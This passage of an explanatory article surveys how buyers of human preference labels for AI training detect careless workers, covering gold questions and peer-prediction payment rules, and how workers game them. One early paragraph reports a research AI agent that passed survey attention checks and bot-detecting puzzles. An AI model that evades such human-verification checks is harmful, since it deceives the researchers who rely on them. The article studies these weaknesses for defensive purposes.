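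But a worker can open a different chatbot in another window, which may well get the planted item right. To catch such workers, the buyer needs items with known answers that popular chatbots get wrong. Yin and colleagues suggest selecting items the AI can't answer, but warn that this may distort the mix of items. The buyer could also use past AI mistakes that people have corrected, though newer models may no longer make them.

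Attention checks offer even less protection, since AI passes nearly all of them. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed them to catch human inattention and misunderstanding. The AI agent that Westwood built for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) also passed logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, reply that Westwood overstates the threat and conflates distinct risks. But even if few people use such software, an attention check is unlikely to catch those who do.

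### Just enough care to pass

Workers can also game a pass mark without AI. Suppose a batch of 200 items contains 20 gold questions, and the buyer pays a $100 bonus to anyone who gets at least 14 of them right. Answering carefully costs the worker $0.20 an item, as before, so a worker who does so for the whole batch almost always passes and nets $60. A worker who answers a random three-quarters of the items carefully and guesses the rest still passes 97% of the time, and nets about $67 on average.

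Liu and colleagues studied this behaviour with a principal-agent model, which economists use for hiring when the employer can't see the worker's effort. The company announces a base payment, a bonus and a test. The worker then chooses the effort level θ that best balances expected pay against effort. The company estimates θ from the answers to *n* gold questions and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough. It can set the pass mark and bonus so that the worker's best choice is the effort level the company wants.

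Even then, workers sometimes fail through bad luck. The main theorem is about how quickly this uncertainty shrinks as the company adds gold questions. It measures the variance of the pass-or-fail result, which is close to the failure rate when failures are rare, and finds that in general the best achievable rate is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

The same expression limits the gap between the company's payoff and what it could achieve if it observed effort directly. The two are connected because the model assumes workers dislike risk, so the company has to pay them extra to accept an uncertain bonus. If workers didn't mind risk, a single gold question would be enough.

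In ordinary statistical testing, the thing being tested doesn't react to the test. A worker whose effort stayed well above the pass mark would fail exponentially less often as the number of gold questions, *n*, grew. A failure rate of 10% with 25 gold questions would drop to roughly 0.01% with 100. At the rate in the theorem, it would drop only to about 4%.

The difference comes from the worker's response to a more precise test. Someone who is almost certain to pass can work a little less and still be almost certain to pass. As *n* grows, the worker can move closer to the mark, keeping a margin of about $\sqrt{(\log n)/n}$. The random error in the estimate is only slightly smaller, about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so some risk of failure remains. The company can raise the mark to get the effort it wants, but it can't stop workers from aiming just above it.

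In theory, paying for each correct answer works better than paying a single bonus. An overlapping team, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), proved in *How Humans Help LLMs* that if pay rises in a straight line with the score on checked items, the company's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of checked items, and that no payment rule can shrink it at a faster rate. Going from 25 to 100 checked items cuts the shortfall by a factor of 4, compared with about 2.4 for a single bonus.

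These rates apply to large numbers of checks, so they don't establish which rule is cheaper with 20 checks. They also depend on workers being able to adjust their effort gradually. If workers could choose only among a few distinct effort levels, a single bonus would work very well, because the company would only need to tell those levels apart. According to Liu and colleagues, pass marks also give the company firmer control over the effort a worker chooses.

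### Choosing the questions

Liu and colleagues conclude from their model that gold questions should have answers on which nearly everyone agrees, because a "wrong" answer isn't evidence of low effort when people split evenly on a question. Gold questions should also look like the ordinary items, since workers who can spot them can work carefully only on those. The researchers suggest using between a few tens of gold questions and about a hundred.

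The researchers find test questions in a preference dataset by running a reward model on all the pairs and keeping those with the most confident predictions. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's predictions matched the recorded preferences for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it predicted most confidently.

They then had 90 Prolific workers choose the safer of two chatbot answers in each of nine pairs, two of which were gold. Half the workers saw gold questions that looked like any other pair. The other half saw the same questions with an added instruction to select a particular response. Everyone received £1, plus £0.50 for getting both gold questions right.

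When the gold questions looked ordinary, workers who answered both correctly were 92.2% accurate on the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. With the added instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The researchers conclude that ordinary-looking gold questions are better for identifying good annotators.

This is weak evidence. The accuracy gap was 11 points for one kind of gold question and 7 for the other. That four-point difference is less than a third of one question out of seven, and chance could easily produce it with 45 workers in each group. The comparison also measures how well gold questions sort workers, not whether they make workers more careful. The workers who failed were still right 81% of the time, so a buyer who removed them would lose many usable labels.

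A more serious weakness of the selection method is that it picks the pairs an AI model finds easiest, so a worker who secretly asks a chatbot should do very well on them. Replacing these pairs with factual questions wouldn't solve this. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that AI-assisted annotation beat unaided human annotation, particularly on objective tasks, where gold questions are easiest to write.

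### Recognised and shared questions

Gold questions stop working once workers recognise them. With the $4.44 bonus, a worker who can spot every gold question can answer those carefully and guess the rest. The worker still expects 42 cents in bonuses per item, but the average cost of care falls from 20 cents to 2, so net earnings rise from 22 cents to 40. Accuracy on the items the buyer needs falls to 50%. A higher bonus doesn't help, because the worker can already earn it without answering the other items carefully.

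The incentive to be careful also weakens when workers recognise only some of the gold questions. If they can spot 80%, an item they don't recognise has only about a 2% chance of being gold, and the buyer would have to raise the bonus to $20.44 to make them answer it carefully.

Workers can recognise gold questions because buyers reuse them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* notes that workers flag repeated questions when the pool is small. Checco and colleagues showed that workers who share information can identify likely gold questions. Random selection and automatically generated variations didn't reliably prevent this.

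People who recognise gold questions don't always neglect the rest. In another experiment by Checco and colleagues, workers classified customer reviews of shoes and clothes, and some of them saw which questions were gold. They spent more time on those questions but were no less accurate on the others than a control group, and their overall accuracy was 87%, compared with the control group's 79%. The researchers suggest that knowing where the tests were may have reduced stress. But these workers knew that the people paying them had told them which questions were gold, so they may have behaved better than workers who had found out in secret.

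Replacing gold questions often enough to keep them secret is expensive, because someone has to establish each answer and the buyer must pay workers for answers it already has. Checco and colleagues estimate that in one job, increasing gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% of all questions would add 54% to the cost of the crowd work. They assume that crowd workers earn the minimum wage and that a gold question costs more than four times that wage to produce. Software can generate gold questions more cheaply for some tasks, but probably not for judgements of taste.

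A buyer can keep workers from recognizing test questions by choosing which items to check after the worker submits them. These audits can work better alone than combined with peer prediction, which scores workers against each other. However, an expert has to judge every item the buyer selects.

### Matters of taste

Expert checks are much less informative when the expert and a careful worker can reasonably disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* models a worker who reads a share η of pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. If *p* is the chance that a careful worker prefers the first answer, and *q* is the chance that the expert does, they agree on a pair with probability

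$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If *p* and *q* are both 70%, a fully careful worker agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of pairs agrees 56.4% of the time. The expert would have to check about 10,000 pairs to tell them apart with a 5% chance of error either way. If *p* and *q* are both 95%, the agreement rates are 90.5% and 82.4%, and about 190 pairs are enough.

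Real datasets contain both close and clear pairs. The researchers calculated that even an ideal test, which makes full use of the true preference probabilities, would need 100 to 500 checked labels per worker on three of the four datasets they examined. If a worker labels 1,000 pairs a week, the company might have to check a few hundred of them every week. A company that could afford that much checking might as well have the experts do the labelling.

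Their alternative is to show workers some pairs twice and check whether they give the same answer. This requires neither an expert nor a known correct answer. In the paper's payment simulations, a careful worker repeats the same choice 99% of the time. A worker who flips a coin on a fifth of pairs would repeat it 89% of the time. About 50 repeated pairs would be enough to tell the two apart.

The test only catches people who choose at random, not those who always pick the longer answer or copy a chatbot that gives the same answer each time. The 99% figure also looks too high, since most workers in Wu's experiment didn't notice when their choices were swapped.

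Gold questions avoid disagreement by using only clear-cut pairs, so they test only the easiest part of the job. Someone who judges the obvious pairs and guesses on the others can pass every gold question. Liu and colleagues' two rules therefore conflict, because the more certain the answer to a gold question is, the less the question resembles the pairs people are unsure about. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that even trained annotators regularly encountered such pairs. Bad labels on these pairs also did the most damage to Wu's reward models.

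A buyer could use close pairs as gold questions anyway and treat the majority's choice as correct. If careful people split 70 to 30 on every pair, a test with 20 questions and a 70% pass mark would fail 39% of careful workers who reported their own preferences. If the buyer paid for each match instead, the bonus would have to be at least $10 to make careful, honest work worth more than guessing. With a $10 bonus, an honest worker would expect 70 cents per item, while a worker who hid their own preferences and correctly predicted the majority every time would expect $1.

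## Paying by comparison with other workers' answers

A buyer without an answer key can use peer prediction, which scores a worker by the statistical relation between that worker's answers and other people's. The simplest version, output agreement, pays workers when their answers match, as it did when Ana and Ben judged medical answers.

In that example, the two answers were equally likely to be better, but many real batches are lopsided. Suppose a developer always shows its new model's answer first and its old model's second, and the first answer is better in 80% of comparisons. A careful worker picks the better answer 80% of the time, whether it is shown first or second, and workers make their mistakes independently. The buyer awards one point per match.

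If Ana and Ben both work carefully, their answers match when both are right (64% of items) and when both are wrong (4%), so each averages 0.68 points per item. If both always answer "first", each averages 1.00 without reading anything.

Careful work isn't even an equilibrium here. A careful Ben says "first" on 68% of items, so Ana can earn 0.68 by always saying "first", the same as she would earn by reading. If reading takes any effort, she does better to stop. When she reads and prefers the second answer, Ben is only 50% likely to agree with her, because the first answer was such a strong favourite beforehand, so she gains nothing by reporting what she saw.

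### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a correction that relies on workers labelling many items. In its simplest version, the buyer gives Ana a point if she and Ben agree on a shared item, then takes a point away if her answer to another item matches Ben's answer to a different one. Matches across different items can't come from both workers examining the same item, so they measure how often the two would agree anyway.

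Two careful workers each say "first" 68% of the time and "second" 32% of the time. They match across different items with probability 0.68² + 0.32² = 0.5648, so each averages 0.68 − 0.5648 = 0.1152 points per item. Two workers who always say "first" match on every item and across different items, so each averages 1 − 1 = 0.

| Ana's strategy | Ben's strategy | Match on same item | Match across items | Ana's average score |
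|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.68 | 0.5648 | 0.1152 |
| Always "first" | Always "first" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always "first" | Careful | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Coin flip | Careful | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Careful, reports the opposite | Careful | 0.32 | 0.4352 | −0.1152 |
| Careful, reports the opposite | Careful, reports the opposite | 0.68 | 0.5648 | 0.1152 |

The last row is a loophole, since two people who both reverse their answers match as often as two honest people. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this unlikely in practice because reversing answers takes as much work as answering honestly and pays no more.

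If the first answer is better with probability π and careful workers are right with probability *p*, two careful workers each average

$$2\pi(1-\pi)(2p-1)^2$$

The reward for care therefore shrinks when a batch is lopsided or its items are hard to judge. If care costs $0.20 an item, as in the earlier examples, a point must be worth at least $1.74 to cover that cost. This minimum rises to $5.85 if the first answer is better 95% of the time instead of 80%, and to $15.63 if the share stays at 80% but careful workers are right only 60% of the time.

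A worker can lose a point on an item, so pay can be negative. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that adding one point to every payment solves this. But at $1.74 a point, an idle worker would then average $1.74 an item and a careful one $1.94, so only 20 cents of the careful worker's pay would reward effort. It would be cheaper to set a minimum of zero on a worker's total pay over several hundred items, since an honest worker's total over that many items is rarely negative.

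Scores on single items are also noisy. A careful worker paired with another careful worker gains a point 30% of the time and loses one 18% of the time, while a coin flipper gains a point 25% of the time and loses one equally often. To tell the two apart with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other, the buyer would need about 400 independent scores. The rule is better suited to setting pay over a long period than to deciding quickly whom to dismiss.

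Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest work is an equilibrium under their rule and that no other equilibrium pays more. The proof assumes that workers who try do better than a coin flip, that they don't know whose answers the buyer will compare with theirs, and that items look alike until someone examines them. If workers can spot hard items at a glance, they can save their effort for the easy ones.

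Always saying "first" is still an equilibrium, though it now pays nothing, because Ana can't score by reading if Ben never reads. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a few trustworthy workers can break this equilibrium, even if the buyer doesn't know who they are, because Ana gains from reading whenever her partner is one of them. Under plain agreement, they note, the reward for matching a trusted worker has to grow as such workers become rarer. Their own rule has much the same problem once effort has a cost. If Ana has a 5% chance of a trusted partner and everyone else is idle, a point must be worth $34.72 before reading covers the 20 cents her effort costs.

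### Scoring what workers believe about each other

The subtraction rule requires the buyer to know very little, far less than the older rule that gave peer prediction its name. Under the older rule, described in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), workers report only their own answers, and the buyer calculates what each answer implies about another worker's. To do this, the buyer has to know how often each answer is better and how accurate workers are.

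In the running example, suppose Ana and Ben are both careful. If Ana prefers the first answer, she should expect Ben to choose it with probability 76%. If she prefers the second, she should expect him to choose the first with probability 50%. The buyer treats her label as the corresponding forecast and pays for its accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Under one such rule, the payment is 1 − (1 − *q*)², where *q* is the forecast probability of the answer Ben chose.

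If Ben works carefully, Ana averages 0.798 by doing the same, 0.775 by always saying "first" and 0.750 by always saying "second". Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and the buyer can multiply the payments until the small gap makes up for the extra effort. But if both workers always say "first", each averages 0.945. Dasgupta and Ghosh cite a proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that when there are two possible answers, constant answers are always equilibria under this method, and at least one of them pays more than honesty.

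Prelec (2004) introduced the Bayesian truth serum in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*. With this method, the buyer doesn't need to know these probabilities, but each worker must predict how many others will give each answer, as well as giving their own. The buyer rewards accurate predictions, and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than workers collectively predicted.

In one example, many careful workers judge a pair in which the second answer is better, and about 80% say "second". Those who do should predict that 50% of the others will agree, and those who say "first" should predict that only 24% will say "second". The average prediction is 45%, so "second" is much more common than predicted and earns a high score. On a pair where the first answer is better, the gap is smaller, because 80% say "first" and the average prediction is 71%. Workers can therefore profit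 from reporting an unusual opinion. Prelec proved that honesty maximises their expected score even if they think they are in the minority.

Honesty is also the best-paid equilibrium, but only with a very large number of workers per item, so a developer that buys three labels per pair can't rely on it. According to Dasgupta and Ghosh, a later version works for small groups but pays the maximum to workers who always give the same answer. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) adds that forms for collecting predictions are cumbersome to design and that people are notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities.

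### More than two possible answers

Shnayder and colleagues extended the subtraction rule to items with more than two possible answers. Their correlated agreement mechanism starts from a table called the delta matrix. For each combination of answers *i* and *j*, it records how much more often two careful workers see that combination on the same item than they would by chance:

$$\Delta_{ij} = P(\text{Ana sees } i,\ \text{Ben sees } j) - P(\text{Ana sees } i)\,P(\text{Ben sees } j)$$

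In the running example, both workers prefer the first answer on 52% of items. Chance would give 0.68² = 46.24%, so this entry is 0.0576. The entry for both preferring the second answer is also 0.0576, and the two entries for disagreement are −0.0576. The positive entries add up to 0.1152, the score that two careful workers earned before.

The mechanism then counts a combination as a match only if its entry is positive. As before, the buyer pays for matches on the same item and subtracts matches across different items. With two possible answers and workers who tend to agree, this is the same rule as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

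The difference shows when labels are similar to each other. Say workers must label the first answer "much better", "slightly better" or "worse", and the delta matrix for careful workers is

| | Ben: much better | Ben: slightly better | Ben: worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: much better** | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| **Ana: slightly better** | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| **Ana: worse** | −0.07 | −0.04 | 0.11 |

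If only identical labels count, honest workers earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.16. But they could agree to write "much better" whenever they judge a response much better or slightly better. They would then collect all four entries in the upper left corner plus the 0.11, a total of 0.22, and the buyer would no longer learn how strong the preferences are. Under the sign rule, "much better" and "slightly better" already match, so honest workers also earn 0.22 and have no reason to merge the labels.

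Similar labels are common in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave each other's work on 104 grading questions. Counting only identical grades is safe if every pair of different grades has a negative entry. This was true of about a third of the questions with three possible grades and none of those with more.

The mechanism is "informed truthful", meaning that no combination of strategies earns more on average than honest reporting by both workers, and any combination in which a worker answers without looking at the item earns strictly less. This follows because each entry of the delta matrix either counts towards the workers' average pay or doesn't, depending on what they report. When both workers are honest, every positive entry counts and no negative one does, so no other strategies can earn more. When a worker gives the same answer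 regardless of the item, the entries that count form whole rows or columns, which always add up to zero.

This guarantee covers groups as small as two workers with three items between them, but it has several conditions:

- The items are statistically alike and independent, and workers can't tell which ones the buyer will use for the subtraction.
- Workers care only about their average pay and the cost of effort.
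- Effort is all or nothing, so a worker either sees the full signal or sees nothing.
- The buyer knows which entries of the delta matrix are positive, and the pattern is the same for every pair of workers.

The condition on effort obscures the fact that the mechanism pays workers to look at the item, but not to make every distinction the buyer asked for. In the three-label example, workers who merge the two degrees of "better" earn 0.22, the same as honest ones. If telling "much better" from "slightly better" takes extra thought, workers earn nothing more for doing it. In roughly half of their grading questions, Shnayder and colleagues found labels that the sign rule couldn't separate.

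A buyer who doesn't know the signs can estimate them from the workers' reports by splitting the items into two halves and scoring each half with the signs estimated from the other. Workers could try to distort the estimate, but they can't earn more under any sign pattern than they would by reporting honestly and being scored with the true signs. Estimating the signs makes the guarantee approximate, and the number of items it requires can grow with the cube of the number of labels, so doubling the labels could require eight times as many items.

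Estimated signs can also make it easier to profit from reversed answers. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, tested correlated agreement on federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. One party reversed its reports, which made the model worse, and still received its full reward. Reversed reports predict other parties' reports as well as honest ones do, so a score that depends only on estimated correlations doesn't fall. The researchers proposed counting only identical reports as matches, as Dasgupta and Ghosh did. This lowered that party's reward in the test, and the researchers proved that it works in a simple two-label case as long as most parties are honest.

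### Agreement as shared information

Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck showed that many of these rules follow from one idea, as Shnayder and colleagues recount. The buyer pays workers for the mutual information between their reports, which is a measure of how much one report reveals about the other. The standard version, in bits, is

$$I = \sum_{i,j} P(i,j)\,\log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

where *P*(*i*, *j*) is how often Ana reports *i* while Ben reports *j* on the same item. It compares the same two quantities as the delta matrix but takes their ratio instead of their difference. In the running example, two careful workers share about 0.05 bits per item. Two who always say "first" share none, because Ana's report reveals nothing about Ben's that the buyer didn't already know. The 0.1152 points from the subtraction rule measure the same dependence on another scale.

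Under this interpretation, honesty pays because guessing on some items, merging labels or adding random errors can only remove information about what the other worker saw. Reversing every answer preserves that information, so an information score can't penalise it.

The argument assumes that workers have nothing in common except their judgement of the item's quality. If two workers can both see which answer is longer, their reports may share far more information when they report length instead of quality. The score would also rise if both consulted the same AI model.

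### A payment rule for comparisons

Preference data also violate correlated agreement's assumption that tasks are independent, because comparisons of the same answers are related. If answer A is better than answer B, and B is better than C, then A is probably better than C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment rule on this dependence.

Take three chatbot answers to one prompt. Ana compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and a third worker, Cleo, compares C with A. Two workers agree if both choose the first answer in their pair or both choose the second. Ana earns +1 if she agrees with Ben and disagrees with Cleo, −1 if she agrees with Cleo and disagrees with Ben, and 0 otherwise. (The paper's own version uses +2, −2 and 0.)

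| Ben chooses | Cleo chooses | Place of C | Ana's pay if she chooses A | Ana's pay if she chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | A over C | Between A (best) and B | +1 | −1 |
| B over C | C over A | Between B (best) and A | −1 | +1 |
| C over B | C over A | Best | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | A over C | Worst | 0 | 0 |

Ana's choice affects her pay only when the other two place C between A and B. She then gains a point if her answer fits their ranking and loses one if it creates a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

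Assume again that careful workers are right 80% of the time on any pair, but that all six rankings of A, B and C are equally likely beforehand. If Ana prefers A to B, then A is probably good and B probably bad, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Ben chooses C over B with probability 56%, and Cleo chooses C over A with probability 44%. Ana expects 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12 points if she reports her preference and −0.12 if she reports the opposite. If all three workers always choose the first answer in their pair, Ana agrees with both of the others and earns nothing.

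The formal condition, strong stochastic transitivity, is that if people prefer A to B more than half the time, and B to C more than half the time, they must prefer A to C more often than they prefer A to B or B to C. The Bradley-Terry formula behind most reward models satisfies this condition. Chen and colleagues proved that, under it, honest reporting is an equilibrium and pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except reversing every answer, which pays the same. Equilibria in which workers use different strategies could pay more, but they would require complicated coordination.

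Chen and colleagues also assume that neither answer is more likely to win beforehand, which rules out the lopsided batch this section began with. Suppose workers can tell that A comes from the new model and that it beats each of B and C 80% of the time, while B and C are evenly matched. Ben then chooses C half the time and Cleo chooses it 32% of the time, so Ana can earn 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18 by always choosing A without reading. Careful work can't earn more than that, even before counting the effort it takes. Hiding which model wrote which answer helps, unless workers recognise the new model's style.

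The rule can also fail when workers' preferences are sharply opposed, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If Ben and Cleo rank answers in the reverse of Ana's order, her honest report earns −0.12 and a false one +0.12. The researchers tested the rule on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. To limit such conflicts, they selected women aged 30 to 49 who mostly grew up in the same part of Japan and had taken over five minutes to rank the sushi. Over 75% of them would have received a positive payment for their real preferences, compared with about half for random answers. Even in this uniform group, with each payment averaged over 100 draws, nearly a quarter would have earned nothing or lost money by answering honestly.

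The rule also requires more data. Each worker judges only one pair, but the buyer needs a third answer to every prompt and someone to compare it with each of the other two. A dataset with two answers per prompt therefore needs three comparisons per prompt instead of one, though the extra comparisons are also useful for training.

Chen and colleagues leave the cost of effort out of their model. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan modelled effort and honesty together in preference labelling and proposed a payment rule called Acyclic Peer Agreement. They defined three properties that a good payment rule should have, but had not yet proved that theirs has them, writing in the abstract that they "hope to prove" it.

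### Plain agreement with shuffled answers

For comparisons, a buyer may not need the subtraction or the third answer. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) have workers rank several answers and pay them for plain agreement. For every pair of answers, a worker gains a point if another worker put the two in the same order and loses one if not. Four answers make six pairs. If careful workers are right on 80% of pairs, two of them agree on 68% and disagree on 32%, so each averages 6 × 0.36 = 2.16 points.

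Paying for plain agreement failed in the lopsided batch because a worker who preferred the second answer had only a 50% chance of agreeing with another worker. If neither answer is favoured beforehand, that chance is 68% whichever answer the worker prefers, so reporting honestly always gives the best chance of agreement. Chen and colleagues proved this for a broad class of ranking models, including ones in which some workers are more accurate than others.

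They also proved that if the other workers are honest, an honest ranking gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given score as a dishonest ranking does. This is stronger than most peer prediction guarantees, which concern average pay, because it also covers a worker who would lose the job by falling below a pass mark.

Workers could still all submit the same fixed ranking, such as the order on the screen. To prevent this, the buyer can shuffle the answers separately for each worker. Two people who always choose the first answer on their own screens will then match only half the time, so if a match earns one point and a mismatch loses one, they average zero. Shuffling once for everybody wouldn't help, because they would all still see the same answer first. Chen and colleagues also suggest rephrasing the answers for each worker, but this is risky if the buyer wants to know which wording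 people prefer.

In simulations, pay under this rule responded more reliably to a worker's accuracy than pay under the alternatives tested, including the rule from *Carrot and Stick*. On real sushi rankings, honest reports mostly earned more than random ones, but the guarantee about reaching any given score didn't hold everywhere. The rule also needs at least two workers to judge the same pair, which the *Carrot and Stick* rule doesn't.

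Shuffling removes only the shortcuts that depend on an answer's position. Chen and colleagues concede that their rule would work less well if people who were supposed to rank peer reviews by quality ranked them by the reviewers' institutions instead. Shuffling also wouldn't stop raters from using the length of a chatbot's answer as a shortcut, because length doesn't change with position on the screen.

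## How workers can raise peer-based scores without doing the work

Under the subtraction rule, workers who always answer "first" score zero, but other shortcuts can earn high scores. In the same lopsided batch, the first answer is better in 80% of pairs and careful workers are right 80% of the time. Suppose the longer answer comes first in half the pairs, and length is unrelated to quality. If Ana and Ben both always choose the longer answer, they match on every shared item and on half of the comparisons across different items. Each then averages 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points per item, while careful, honest workers average 0.1152.

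| Ana's strategy | Ben's strategy | Match on same item | Match across items | Ana's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.68 | 0.5648 | 0.1152 |
| Picks the longer answer | Picks the longer answer | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Picks the longer answer | Careful | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Careful | Picks the longer answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The manipulation gain (pay after a manipulation divided by pay for honest work) is about 4.3. Both workers being careful is an equilibrium, and so is both basing their answers on length, because a worker who switches alone sees their score drop to zero.

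Paying more per point doesn't make careful work the more profitable choice. At $5 a point, with care costing $0.20 an item, careful workers net about $0.38 an item, while workers who pick the longer answer get $2.50. Even with perfect judgement, careful workers would average 0.32 points an item in this batch, less than the 0.5 earned by picking the longer answer. They would average 0.5 in a batch where each answer was equally likely to be better.

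The shortcut can also spread gradually. If the buyer compares Ana with a random colleague, she earns more by going by length once about 12% of her colleagues do. Each worker who switches then makes switching more attractive to the rest.

### Why the guarantees miss this

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no equilibrium pays more than honest work. This seems to contradict the table because their proof, like most in this field, assumes that each worker has only one signal about an item. A worker can report, distort or ignore that signal, but can't report something else about the item instead. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism has the same limitation, and that workers who coordinate on an unintended signal may do better than honest ones.

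Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, turned the limitation into an impossibility proof. It has three premises:

- Workers can learn more than one thing about an item. A considered judgement takes effort, while a cheap signal, such as an essay's length or the number of spelling mistakes, takes almost none.
- The buyer calculates pay only from workers' reports, without any ground truth.
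- The payment rule is "universal", meaning that it works for any group of three or more and the buyer doesn't need to know how careful judgements are distributed.

Under any peer-based scoring rule that makes careful, honest work an equilibrium, workers could all do better by reporting a signal that takes less effort to obtain but has exactly the same statistical pattern as careful judgements. Their reports would agree and disagree just as often, so the buyer could not distinguish them from honest reports and would have to pay the same. The workers would all be better off than if they had all been honest because they would save the effort.

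This proves that every universal rule fails in some setting, but a rule could still work on a given batch of data if careful workers agreed strongly and no low-effort signal produced as much agreement. Preference labelling looks like a bad case because careful people often disagree about quality, while everyone can see which response is longer.

For simplicity, the 2016 proof used a low-effort signal unrelated to quality. In a later version, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), the signal is partly related to quality. This is more realistic, since longer answers are sometimes better, and it means that labels based on the signal can look plausible.

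A buyer who suspects that workers are following length can restrict the subtraction to items where the longer answer is in the same position. Workers who follow length then match across different items as often as on the same item, so they score zero, while careful workers still average 0.1152. But this works only for cues the buyer has thought of and can measure. Workers could switch to the answer with more bullet points, the one with the more confident tone, or the one an AI model prefers.

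### What the buyer has to know

Even when workers have only one signal, a buyer who knows nothing about it can't guarantee honest reports. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) examines when a scoring rule can make honest reporting strictly better for a worker than any other strategy, assuming the other workers are honest. It shows that this is possible only if the buyer could recover the labels on one worker's answers after someone hid them but left the statistics intact.

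In the running example, Ben says "first" on 76% of the items where Ana gives one answer and on 50% of those where she gives the other. A buyer who knows that careful workers agree more often than chance can tell that an honest Ana would say "first" on the items in the 76% group. A buyer who doesn't know this can't tell an honest Ana from one who reverses every answer, and so can't pay the honest one more.

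Zheng and colleagues give an exact condition for rules that score each item separately. The buyer must be able to divide a worker's possible beliefs about other workers into regions, one for each answer, that form a power diagram, which is a map drawn by weighted distance from a set of points. The diagram's parameters must also change linearly with the overall frequencies of other workers' answers.

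With two answers, the map is a single cut-off. Under plain agreement the cut-off is 50%. One of Ana's two possible beliefs about Ben is also 50%, so she gained nothing by honestly reporting "second". The subtraction rule moves the cut-off to 68%, which is how often Ben answers "first" overall, and this lies between her two beliefs.

### Whether workers would find the same shortcut

Workers who never meet would have to settle on the same cue. Miller and colleagues doubted that they would, and argued that people with little chance to communicate would probably choose the honest equilibrium, partly for ethical reasons.

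However, workers can still score well without all following the same cue. Suppose half the workers follow length and half follow the number of bullet points, each cue favours the first answer half the time, and the two cues favour the same answer in 70% of pairs. Two workers with the same cue average 0.5 points, and two with different cues average 0.2. A worker with a random partner therefore expects 0.35, three times the honest score. The 2020 paper makes a similar point about students who grade each other's essays. A large class might not agree on one superficial feature, but students who combine several could still arrive at similar estimates.

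Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested coordination directly with 1,988 MTurk workers in 861 games. In each round, the players visited one of two kinds of house, chosen at random, and each secretly received a sweet. One kind of house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both gave out gummy bears the rest of the time. Each player then told a clown which sweet they got, and the clown paid them according to what the other players claimed. Players earned $1 plus their average payment per round. They couldn't talk but could see a summary of the others' earlier claims.

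The researchers tried four peer payment rules. Games had three players under the first two rules and four players under the others.

| Payment rule | Expected pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that ended in coordination | Games that ended in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 for either | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
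| 3 | $0.90 | $0.80, and not an equilibrium | Under 5% on a three-to-one split | None |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% on M&M's | None |

Under the first rule, players averaged $1.13, a manipulation gain of about 1.24. The second rule paid equally for both claims, so neither was an obvious choice to coordinate on, but many groups still settled on one. Players received gummy bears slightly more often, in 55% of cases, and some said afterwards that they had coordinated on gummy bears for that reason.

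The third and fourth rules made coordination difficult or unprofitable, and it nearly disappeared, but honesty didn't replace it. More than half the players under the third rule made nearly random claims, perhaps because they couldn't work out what paid best. Another group played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds of them told the truth in every round.

This is good evidence that people can coordinate without talking, but weaker evidence that flat pay produces better labels. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the players had many rounds in which to learn and that telling the truth took no effort. Recognizing a gummy bear is easier than reading and comparing two chatbot answers. The experiment also used older payment rules, not the subtraction rule. Labellers often can't see what others have chosen, though workers who share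 a chat channel could tell each other.

### What other trials show

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for paying people whose answers the buyer can't check, and concluded that organisations shouldn't adopt them yet because the evidence is "sparse and weak". The main obstacle is complexity, since an incentive can't influence people who don't understand it.

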